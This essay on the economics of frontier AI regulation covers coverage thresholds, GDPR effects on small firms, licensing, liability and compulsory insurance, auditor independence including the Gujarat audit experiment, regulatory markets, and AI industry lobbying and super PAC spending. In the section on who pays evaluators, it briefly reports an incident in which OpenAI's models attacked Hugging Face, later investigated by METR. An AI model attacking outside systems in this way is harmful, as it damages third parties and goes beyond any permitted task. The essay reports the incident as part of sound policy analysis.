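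A spending test set that high exempts start-ups and needs updating less often than a compute threshold, because the list of companies that spend billions changes more slowly than their models do. A company could try to avoid the test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience with such arrangements, and that a sham would be obvious with so few firms involved.

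They worry that a rule for big spenders would miss dangerous models from companies that spend little, for example if the ability to help with bioweapons spreads to developers well behind the leaders. They say they have no very good answer to this, but they still expect the biggest developers to need rules of their own.

Anthropic has moved towards a test that combines compute with company size. Its earlier transparency proposal would have covered companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed covering developers that train models above 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The compute threshold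 is a tenth of the American one, and the revenue threshold is five times that in Anthropic's earlier proposal. This would bring in more models from large companies and leave out more small companies, including some of Anthropic's would-be competitors.

The table applies four triggers to five invented companies. The first trigger combines the American compute threshold with the $500 million revenue test for heavier duties.

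| Company | Over 10^26 and over $500m revenue | Over 10^25 alone | Over $1bn research spending | Anthropic's 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant: $20bn revenue, $10bn research, largest model 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient leader: $3bn revenue, $2.5bn research, 8 × 10^25 | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Rich laboratory with few sales: $20m revenue, $1.5bn research, 2 × 10^26 | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
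| Start-up: $200m revenue, $150m research, 2 × 10^25 | Missed | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Cheap follower: $50m revenue, $200m research, 5 × 10^24 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Sacks's complaint applies to the second trigger, the only one that covers the start-up. Anthropic's test covers the same companies here as the simple spending test, so its compute threshold makes no difference. But the threshold would exempt a company that earns a lot from AI and trains only small models.

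No current trigger covers a developer that matches leading models at low cost. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers might eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous abilities trigger the law, developers have a reason not to look for them. A government laboratory that did its own testing would avoid this problem, but it would cost money.

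### What happened under the GDPR

The closest comparison whose effects have been measured is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, wherever it is based, and gives small firms little relief.

In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared firms more and less exposed to European consumers before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, using data from 61 countries and 34 industries. The more exposed firms' profits fell by 8 per cent and their sales by 2 per cent. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost double the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

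Market concentration also rose, at least for a while. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, the websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

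This result is more worrying for AI than the profit figures are, because the website owners themselves dropped the small suppliers. A bank choosing a chatbot might similarly prefer a developer with an audited safety plan, in case a regulator asks. If so, a small developer that the law exempts could still lose the customer, or have to pay for an audit that the law doesn't require.

Entry fell as well. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and launches of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the GDPR took effect. Some of the departing apps were probably abandoned or careless with people's data, so not all of this is a loss, but that reasoning applies less well to the fall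 in launches.

The law also led companies to use less data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng, uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. The European firms cut the data they stored by 26 per cent and their data processing by 15 per cent. The researchers calculated that the law raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent on average.

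These studies are good evidence that a broad rule without exemptions hurts small firms more than large ones. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI laws, which cover dozens of companies at most and exempt small ones from the heavier duties. The privacy law also raised the cost of an everyday input, whereas a safety plan is mostly a fixed cost. The studies did not measure the benefit to people whose data stayed private.

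### How a licence differs from a duty to publish

A developer with a duty to publish can release its model when it chooses and face a penalty later if the paperwork is false, whereas a developer that needs a licence has to wait for an official, who may refuse. Even apart from lawyers' fees, waiting costs small companies more because they have fewer other products to sell in the meantime. A six-month wait would cost a start-up with one product and spending of $10 million a month $60 million, and might put it out of business. A company with ten products could keep selling the other nine.

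Licensing reduces entry in the ordinary occupations where economists have measured it. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), compared workers on either side of state borders where only one state required a licence for the job. The licence reduced the number of people working in the job by 17 to 27 per cent on average.

Medical devices are a closer parallel, since the product is technical and the approval comes before sale. Ariel Dora Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the American regulator waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer than companies that followed with similar ones. Small firms were less likely to be first. The novelty of the technology had little to do with the wait, but approval became noticeably faster once the regulator published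 objective guidelines. The American government's improvised AI approvals of 2026 had no published criteria, which may have made them slower.

Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2023) studies the reverse change, in which the regulator moved some types of medical device into a less demanding category. More firms entered, and new inventions increased most among small and inexperienced ones. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably rise. Opponents of AI licences can fairly cite this. But a faulty implant hurts one patient at a time and leaves a record, so a few years of data can show whether loosening the rules did harm. Going a few years without a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence about the risk of a rare one.

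Banking suggests that regulation may not be the main reason when few new firms enter a market. The number of new American banks fell from more than 100 a year before the financial crisis to less than one a year after it, and many people blamed the stricter rules. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016) that at least 75 per cent of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, mainly because low interest rates made new banks unprofitable. The Federal Reserve is one of the regulators in question, though others can repeat their method. Similarly, if few new frontier developers appear after a licensing law, the price of chips may be the reason.

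The size of the effect depends on how many companies would have trained a model above the threshold if no licence were required. Few newcomers can afford a billion-dollar training run, with or without a licence. But a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would also cover companies like Mistral, for which a licence requirement could matter a lot.

### Cloud and chip firms as police

To enforce a compute threshold, a government needs someone to report who is training which models. Data centres are large, few and hard to hide, so cloud firms are a natural choice. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed that these firms keep records of their biggest customers, verify their identities and in some cases cut them off. In January of that year, the Commerce Department had proposed a similar rule, which would have made American cloud firms identify foreign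 customers and report when one of them trained a large model.

Customer checks favour large cloud firms, because a checking system costs much the same to build for 100 clients as for 100,000. If start-ups had to report their training plans, Google or Microsoft might also learn what a rival was doing, unless the law sent the reports straight to the government. But the checks could hurt cloud firms too, since customers who dislike being watched may buy their own chips or rent abroad, and a firm that wrongly cuts off a client risks a lawsuit.

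The AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule issued in January 2025, would have treated large and small firms differently. It capped exports of advanced chips to most countries and controlled exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest American cloud companies could apply for a special status that let them build data centres around the world under one authorisation, if they met security conditions and kept most of their computing in the United States and close allies. Smaller firms would have had to get permission country by country or stay within the caps. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, so nobody knows how much business it would have shifted.

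Chip makers have less to gain. When the American government began requiring an export licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of chips that quarter. Members of Congress then proposed that exported chips include a way to check their location. Nvidia opposed building in any remote control, arguing that hackers could exploit it. It also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign buyers may not want a chip that the American government could control. A chip maker might profit from a rule that made customers replace their old chips with traceable ones, unless they bought Chinese chips instead.

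backslashN called Kaplan's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a secret project would need fewer chips than planners had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing it takes to produce dangerous abilities. He guessed that a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the newest methods. If he is right, monitoring would work for a while longer. But as training runs get smaller, governments have to involve more cloud firms, and the ones they would have to add are the small firms least able to afford the monitoring.

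## Who gains from liability rules and mandatory audits?

Liability law has no general exemption for small companies, so a developer that falls below a compute or revenue threshold can still be sued. But liability can burden small companies the least, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

### Damages that a company cannot pay

Most accident law uses one of two rules. Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American courts use negligence for most accidents and strict liability for a few things, such as explosives and some defective products. They have only begun to decide which applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a bereaved mother's suit against Character.AI proceed under product liability law, and the two sides later settled.

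Suppose running a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. Under strict liability, a firm with $50 billion would have to pay in full, so its expected bill is also $10 million. A firm with $100 million could lose only what it has, so its expected bill is $1 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything it owes. His example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

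The smaller firm also has less reason to be careful. Suppose $3 million a year of extra testing would halve the risk, preventing $5 million of expected harm. Both firms ought to pay for it. Under strict liability the large firm does, because its expected bill falls by $5 million. The small firm's bill falls by only $500,000, so it skips the testing.

Negligence does somewhat better, as Shavell showed, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treat the testing as reasonable care, a firm that skips it risks 1 per cent of its assets a year, and one that buys it risks nothing. Testing is then worthwhile for firms with more than $300 million, compared with $600 million under strict liability. The firm with $100 million skips it under either rule.

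*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, reversed this ranking for precautions that cost money rather than effort. A firm that an accident would bankrupt anyway doesn't bear the full cost of these precautions, because the money it spends on them would otherwise go to victims after an accident. Shavell later noted that this effect matters less when accidents are rare. In the example, it lowers the cut-off under strict liability only from $600 million to $597 million.

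Liability on its own therefore gives the small firm a cost advantage of $9 million a year over a rival that runs the same risk, which is the reverse of raising rivals' costs. Legal fees reduce the advantage, since a company pays its lawyers even when it wins, and a $5 million defence would use 5 per cent of the small firm's assets.

Large firms can try to get the same advantage by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, because courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980.

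### What compulsory insurance changes

Compulsory insurance removes the small firm's advantage. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that most such laws set a required sum and make a firm insure whatever part its own assets don't cover. If the sum is $1 billion, the large firm needs no insurance. The small firm must insure about $900 million, which would cost about $9 million a year if the insurer charged only the expected cost of claims. The table adds each firm's premium to its own expected losses.

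| Rule | Firm with $100 million | Firm with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $1 million a year (1% of assets) | $10 million a year (0.02%) |
| With a $500 million requirement | $5 million (5%) | $10 million (0.02%) |
| With a $1 billion requirement | $10 million (10%) | $10 million (0.02%) |

With full insurance, both firms pay the same premium for the same risk, but the small one's premium takes a tenth of its assets every year. Some small firms would close, including some whose work is worth more than the harm it risks but that can't raise the premium in advance. Shavell therefore thought the best insurance requirement might well be lower than the full harm.

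Insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can check what they do. An insurer that could verify the extra testing would cut the small firm's premium by about $4.5 million, and the firm would then buy the testing. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium is the same whether or not the firm tests, and the firm has less of its own money at stake than it would without insurance. Shavell concluded that in this case it may be better to require a minimum level of assets, which would exclude poor firms.

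Insurers may not want to cover AI claims. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers including WR Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude such claims from their policies. If no insurer sells this cover, requiring firms to buy it would in effect ban every firm that isn't rich enough to do without it.

Even the richest developers could not pay full damages for a catastrophe. If an AI-assisted pandemic cost $1 trillion, a firm with $50 billion could pay at most a twentieth of the damage. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that might easily have become uninsurable disasters, so that developers pay for the risk while they still have money.

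Congress dealt with the same difficulty in nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor operators carry private insurance, now about $500 million a site. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the bill, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Victims get a reliable source of compensation and operators get a cap on their liability, while the public bears the risk of any costs above it. A similar scheme for AI would make OpenAI help pay for an accident at Meta, giving each company a reason to care about the other's safety testing.

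### Developers, deployers and publishers of open weights

Several companies may contribute to the same harm. If a hospital's chatbot recommends a fatal dose, the patient's family might sue the hospital, the firm that built the chatbot or the developer of the underlying model.

Developers gain when deployers are liable, and large developers also gain an advantage over smaller ones because they can afford to cover their customers' legal costs. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to cover some customers' costs if copyright holders sued those customers. A start-up may not have the money to keep such a promise, so a bank that bears the legal risk of its chatbot has a reason to buy from a large developer even if a start-up's model is just as good. Making developers liable removes this reason and helps deployers, especially small ones, though developers would recover part of the cost through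 higher prices.

Publishers of open-weight models are in a harder position, since they earn nothing from most users and have no control over them. If publishers had to pay for any harm users caused, many would stop publishing, and closed developers would lose free competitors. If publishers owe nothing, victims can sue only the people who run the models. Those people may be start-ups with no money or criminals nobody can find, and then the victims bear the loss.

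The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes software companies liable for defects without proof of negligence. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that sells a product containing such software is liable for the software's defects. This protects hobbyists and universities and puts the burden on deployers. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives a model away and earns money from related services.

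### Bills to extend or limit liability

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to escape liability, and would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits. Without that last rule, injured people could not collect damages from even a rich Chinese developer if it had no assets in the United States.

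A bill that Rhode Island state senator Victoria Gu introduced in 2025 goes further. It would make even careful developers pay for harm to people who weren't using the model, whenever a human who did what the model did would be liable. Weil has argued publicly for this approach. California passed a narrower law that year, AB 316, which bars companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

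The main federal bill to limit developers' liability is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced in June 2025. It covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. A developer that published specified information about its model and kept it up to date would be immune from civil lawsuits over errors, unless it had been reckless or worse. The professional would remain liable. Doctors would learn more about the tools they use, but they would lose the chance to share liability with a much richer company.

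The Illinois safe-harbour bill would protect developers from liability when the harm is greatest. In spring 2026 OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Both companies build similar models and would have saved similar sums, so exposure to lawsuits can't by itself explain why they disagreed.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 began in March 2025 as a generous safe harbour. Private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models and applications, and certification would have been a complete defence to lawsuits over injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's first hearing, noted that the defence would cover deployers as well as developers. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving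 software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

The committee's analysis also warned that deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, since ignorance would help them show that they had meant no harm, and that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, was in Yandle's terms both a Baptist and a possible bootlegger. It hoped to become a certifier, and told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of bodies with the necessary expertise.

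The strongest criticism of the shield came from the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members earn their living from such lawsuits, and from a coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity. The coalition asked the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, to remove the shield.

Technology companies would have gained the most from the shield, but their associations also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the criteria were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on existing international standards bodies.

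McNerney gave up the bill's liability protection in stages. At the April 2025 hearing he agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, which meant that courts would assume a certified developer had taken due care until the other side produced evidence against it. Deployers lost their protection entirely. By January 2026 the presumption no longer appeared among the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet then objected that the bill lacked "clear incentives", which was fair, since the bill no longer offered developers legal protection.

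Newsom signed the law on 9 September 2026. The provisions that remain in the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), require a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in judging AI risks. Developers need not hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the consumer lawyers had said courts could already do. An audit may also help plaintiffs, for example if it identified a fault that the developer ignored.

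Most of the bill's opponents got something they had asked for. The lawyers and consumer groups got the shield removed. Industry had complained that it was given no role in the scheme, and the law requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Chamber had also argued in 2026 that a proposed seven-member standards commission couldn't master so many fields, and the law doesn't include the commission. Fathom lost the feature that would have made certificates most valuable to buyers, but it can still apply for state recognition.

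### A profession that hardly exists

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell certain AI audits in California. Auditors must pay a yearly fee, disclose information about themselves and avoid financial ties that could affect their judgement. The public can report misconduct to the state.

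Registration controls entry to the trade, so Stigler would have looked for the people it favours. Accountants are the obvious candidates, because the law exempts licensed ones from some reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. Their own regulator already supervises them, which is a reasonable ground for an exemption, but a small firm of machine-learning specialists will face paperwork that a large accounting firm avoids. An earlier draft also banned auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way.

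Demand for audits has grown more slowly than the rules for auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed several California bills, including the frontier safety law SB 53, that had once required independent AI audits. None of these requirements had become law by July 2026. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other industry groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no common standards.

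The objection has some merit, since a bad audit can give false reassurance. But the Chamber and TechNet also opposed SB 813, which was meant to supply the missing standards. If an industry opposes audits because there are no qualified auditors, and then opposes a law for qualifying them, it can delay audits for a long time.

California's first mandate came in September 2026 through a different law, SB 1119, which requires outside child-safety audits of companion chatbots, as Lau and colleagues noted. Together with Illinois's audits of frontier developers, due in 2028, the law guarantees evaluators some customers. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

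### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. California's SB 813 likewise lets evaluators charge the companies they assess at market rates, so long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That condition prevents the most obvious kind of corruption, but a company can still pick an auditor known to be lenient and drop a strict one.

AI auditors also have very few clients. If an auditor has five clients who each pay $2 million a year, a harsh report that drives one away cuts its income by a fifth, and may put off the other four as well. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one.

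Evaluators that don't charge fees can also depend on developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website, reports that the work used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI. METR used a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. The article gives no sign that this affected the findings, but few outside evaluators could have paid for the same work.

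### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether payment corrupts audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. The plants hired and paid their auditors, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years.

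The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to new rules. These plants could no longer choose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more, and the least accurate earned less. The other plants stayed under the old rules.

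Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audit readings wrongly showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little notice. For particulates (fine dust and soot), 59 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, but the ordinary audits reported only 7 per cent doing so, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the cost of taking the samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

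Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell by a moderate 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

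Gujarat already had strict rules for auditors. They had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years running, and could lose their licence over a false report. These rules did little good while the plants chose and paid the auditors. The new AI laws rely heavily on rules of this type.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues thought that each supported the others. For example, an auditor who is randomly assigned but earns too little to take samples may still make up the results. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

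For AI, random assignment and a central fund would be easy to copy, and Anthropic's June 2026 framework suggests pooled funding for evaluators. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second engineer can sample the same chimney a week later and compare numbers, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so a regulator would have trouble telling leniency from a difference of opinion. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors, and California's experience suggests that there are still few.

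### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose giving private bodies a larger role than auditing. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, though he worked at OpenAI when they published the first draft in 2019. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the details to industry lets companies make decisions that belong to voters.

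In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would decide what results it wants, such as a low rate of accidents from self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulator could write its own requirements, check that companies met them and punish violations. For example, a bank's regulator might run software that continually sampled the bank's transactions to test its AI. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among regulators to produce better and cheaper methods than a government agency would, and they think one private regulator could hold licences in many countries.

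This differs from the Illinois audits, where the state writes the duties and the auditor only checks them. It resembles the original SB 813 without the shield, and the competing private bodies that Dean Ball prefers. The federal FRONTIER Act also licenses evaluators but keeps the duties in the statute.

Anthropic would be a customer in such a market, and customers like having a choice of regulators. Clark's position at Anthropic is therefore a reason to read the proposal carefully, although he made the argument before the company existed. The private regulators would be the clearest winners, because the law would require every covered company to hire one. Small developers might gain if competition lowered fees, but they would lose if the private regulators designed their services for the largest clients.

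The companies would choose and pay their regulators, as the Gujarat factories chose and paid their auditors. To address this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit the private regulators against the results it had set. This could work for card fraud or car accidents, which happen often enough to measure. A private regulator whose clients had ten times as many crashes as other companies would soon lose its licence. But a strict regulator and a lenient one might both report no engineered pandemics for twenty years, and by then most developers would have moved to the cheaper one.

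## What AI companies have lobbied and paid for

Theory suggests that a developer with a choice of regulators would pick the more lenient one. Lobbying reports, letters to federal agencies, election spending and one leaked bill show part of what developers have asked for.

### Lobbying by company

Companies that lobby the American federal government report their spending every quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a report by the government watchdog POGO.

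The table gives the latest separate figure for each company. The 2025 figures come mostly from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Those for 2026 come from Gold (Quartz, 2026), Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes the *Financial Times*'s count for the first half of the year.

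| Company | Quarterly spending in 2025 | Latest quarterly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8m (third quarter) | $5.9m (third quarter of 2026) |
| Amazon | $4.4m (third quarter) | $4.4m (second quarter of 2026) |
| Google | $3.6m (third quarter) | About $3.3m (average, first half of 2026) |
| Microsoft | $2.0m (third quarter) | About $2.5m (average, first half of 2026) |
| Anthropic | Over $1m (third quarter) | $1.97m (second quarter of 2026) |
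| Nvidia | $1.9m (third quarter) | $1.25m (second quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | About $0.6m (average, first half) | $1.2m (second quarter of 2026) |

POGO's total implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their separate figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have also counted the reports that outside lobbying firms file for the same clients.

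Meta's and Amazon's lobbying spending has stayed roughly the same, and the growth has come from the AI laboratories. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbyists in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026), and $3.53 million in the first half of 2026. Companies also lobby through trade associations. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) counted $41 million in lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their main associations in those six months, 8 per cent more than a year before.

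These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, and much of it has nothing to do with frontier safety. In early 2026, Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety, copyright and training workers to use AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI talked to lawmakers about copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's main subjects in the second quarter included safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

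The lobbying reports name the subject a company lobbied on but not the side it took. Anthropic and Nvidia both list export controls, but Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter limits on selling chips to China and Nvidia has argued against them. A combined total for "AI industry lobbying" therefore includes money spent on opposing sides. The election spending shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

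### What companies put in writing

Lobbying meetings leave little public record, but American agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments on proposed rules, and they publish most of the comments they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses these comments to look for information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators' decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

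The team gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies. It kept only proposals to which the agency had later responded, for example with guidance or a report. It then dropped attachments under two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments. The team used one of Google's Gemini models to identify the sources cited in each comment. On comments marked up by hand, the model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, and about four in five of those it reported were correct.

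Businesses sent 709 of these comments, more than any other group, but at equal length their comments cited fewer sources than those of every group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and Tran and colleagues suggest that firms may leave that work to the associations that represent them.

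Earlier public health research had found that businesses cited their own work more than others did, and the researchers expected the same here. About half of the business comments cited the company's own material at least once, much the same as for other groups. Just 38 commenters, ten of them businesses, made 55 per cent of all such citations. Of the company research that businesses cited, 64 per cent had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. The paper's counts show universities citing their own research far more often than businesses, which contradicts the statement in its discussion that businesses do so most often.

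On this evidence, companies are not overwhelming agencies with technical documents. That agrees with the interviews by Wei and colleagues, in which only one of 17 experts treated information overload as an important channel. But counting citations would miss companies' most important advantage, which is information nobody else has. If a developer describes how its unreleased model behaved in testing but adds no footnote, the study records the description as no evidence at all. Tran and colleagues also did not test whether any comment changed a rule, though they cite earlier research that found businesses had more effect on final rules than other commenters. A company whose lobbyists meet Commerce Department officials in person may also see little reason to cite evidence in its written comments.

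### Two camps of super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two rival networks of super PACs dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 midterm elections, and each had separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The group was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions in 2024 to defeat the industry's critics and reward its friends in both parties.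 Leading the Future likewise set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them (Stan, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, 2026).

Public First launched some months later to oppose it, and calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million in two donations to the network's non-profit group, Public First Action (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

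*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its budget for campaigns. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee backing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. The other side's money is also hard to trace. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

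Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District and came second to Micah Lasher in June. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

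By defeating Bores, its main target, Leading the Future showed other legislators that writing such a law might hurt them politically. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation, and Bores told reporters that the spending had drawn attention to the issue. Bores lost with about twice as much money on his side, so the race is also poor evidence that AI money decides elections.

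### The November results

News reports after the election put combined spending by crypto and AI at $250 million. About $170 million of that came from crypto, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to her tracker, which Stan cites. AI donors had announced more than the super PACs spent, with Quartz counting at least $265 million in commitments by July.

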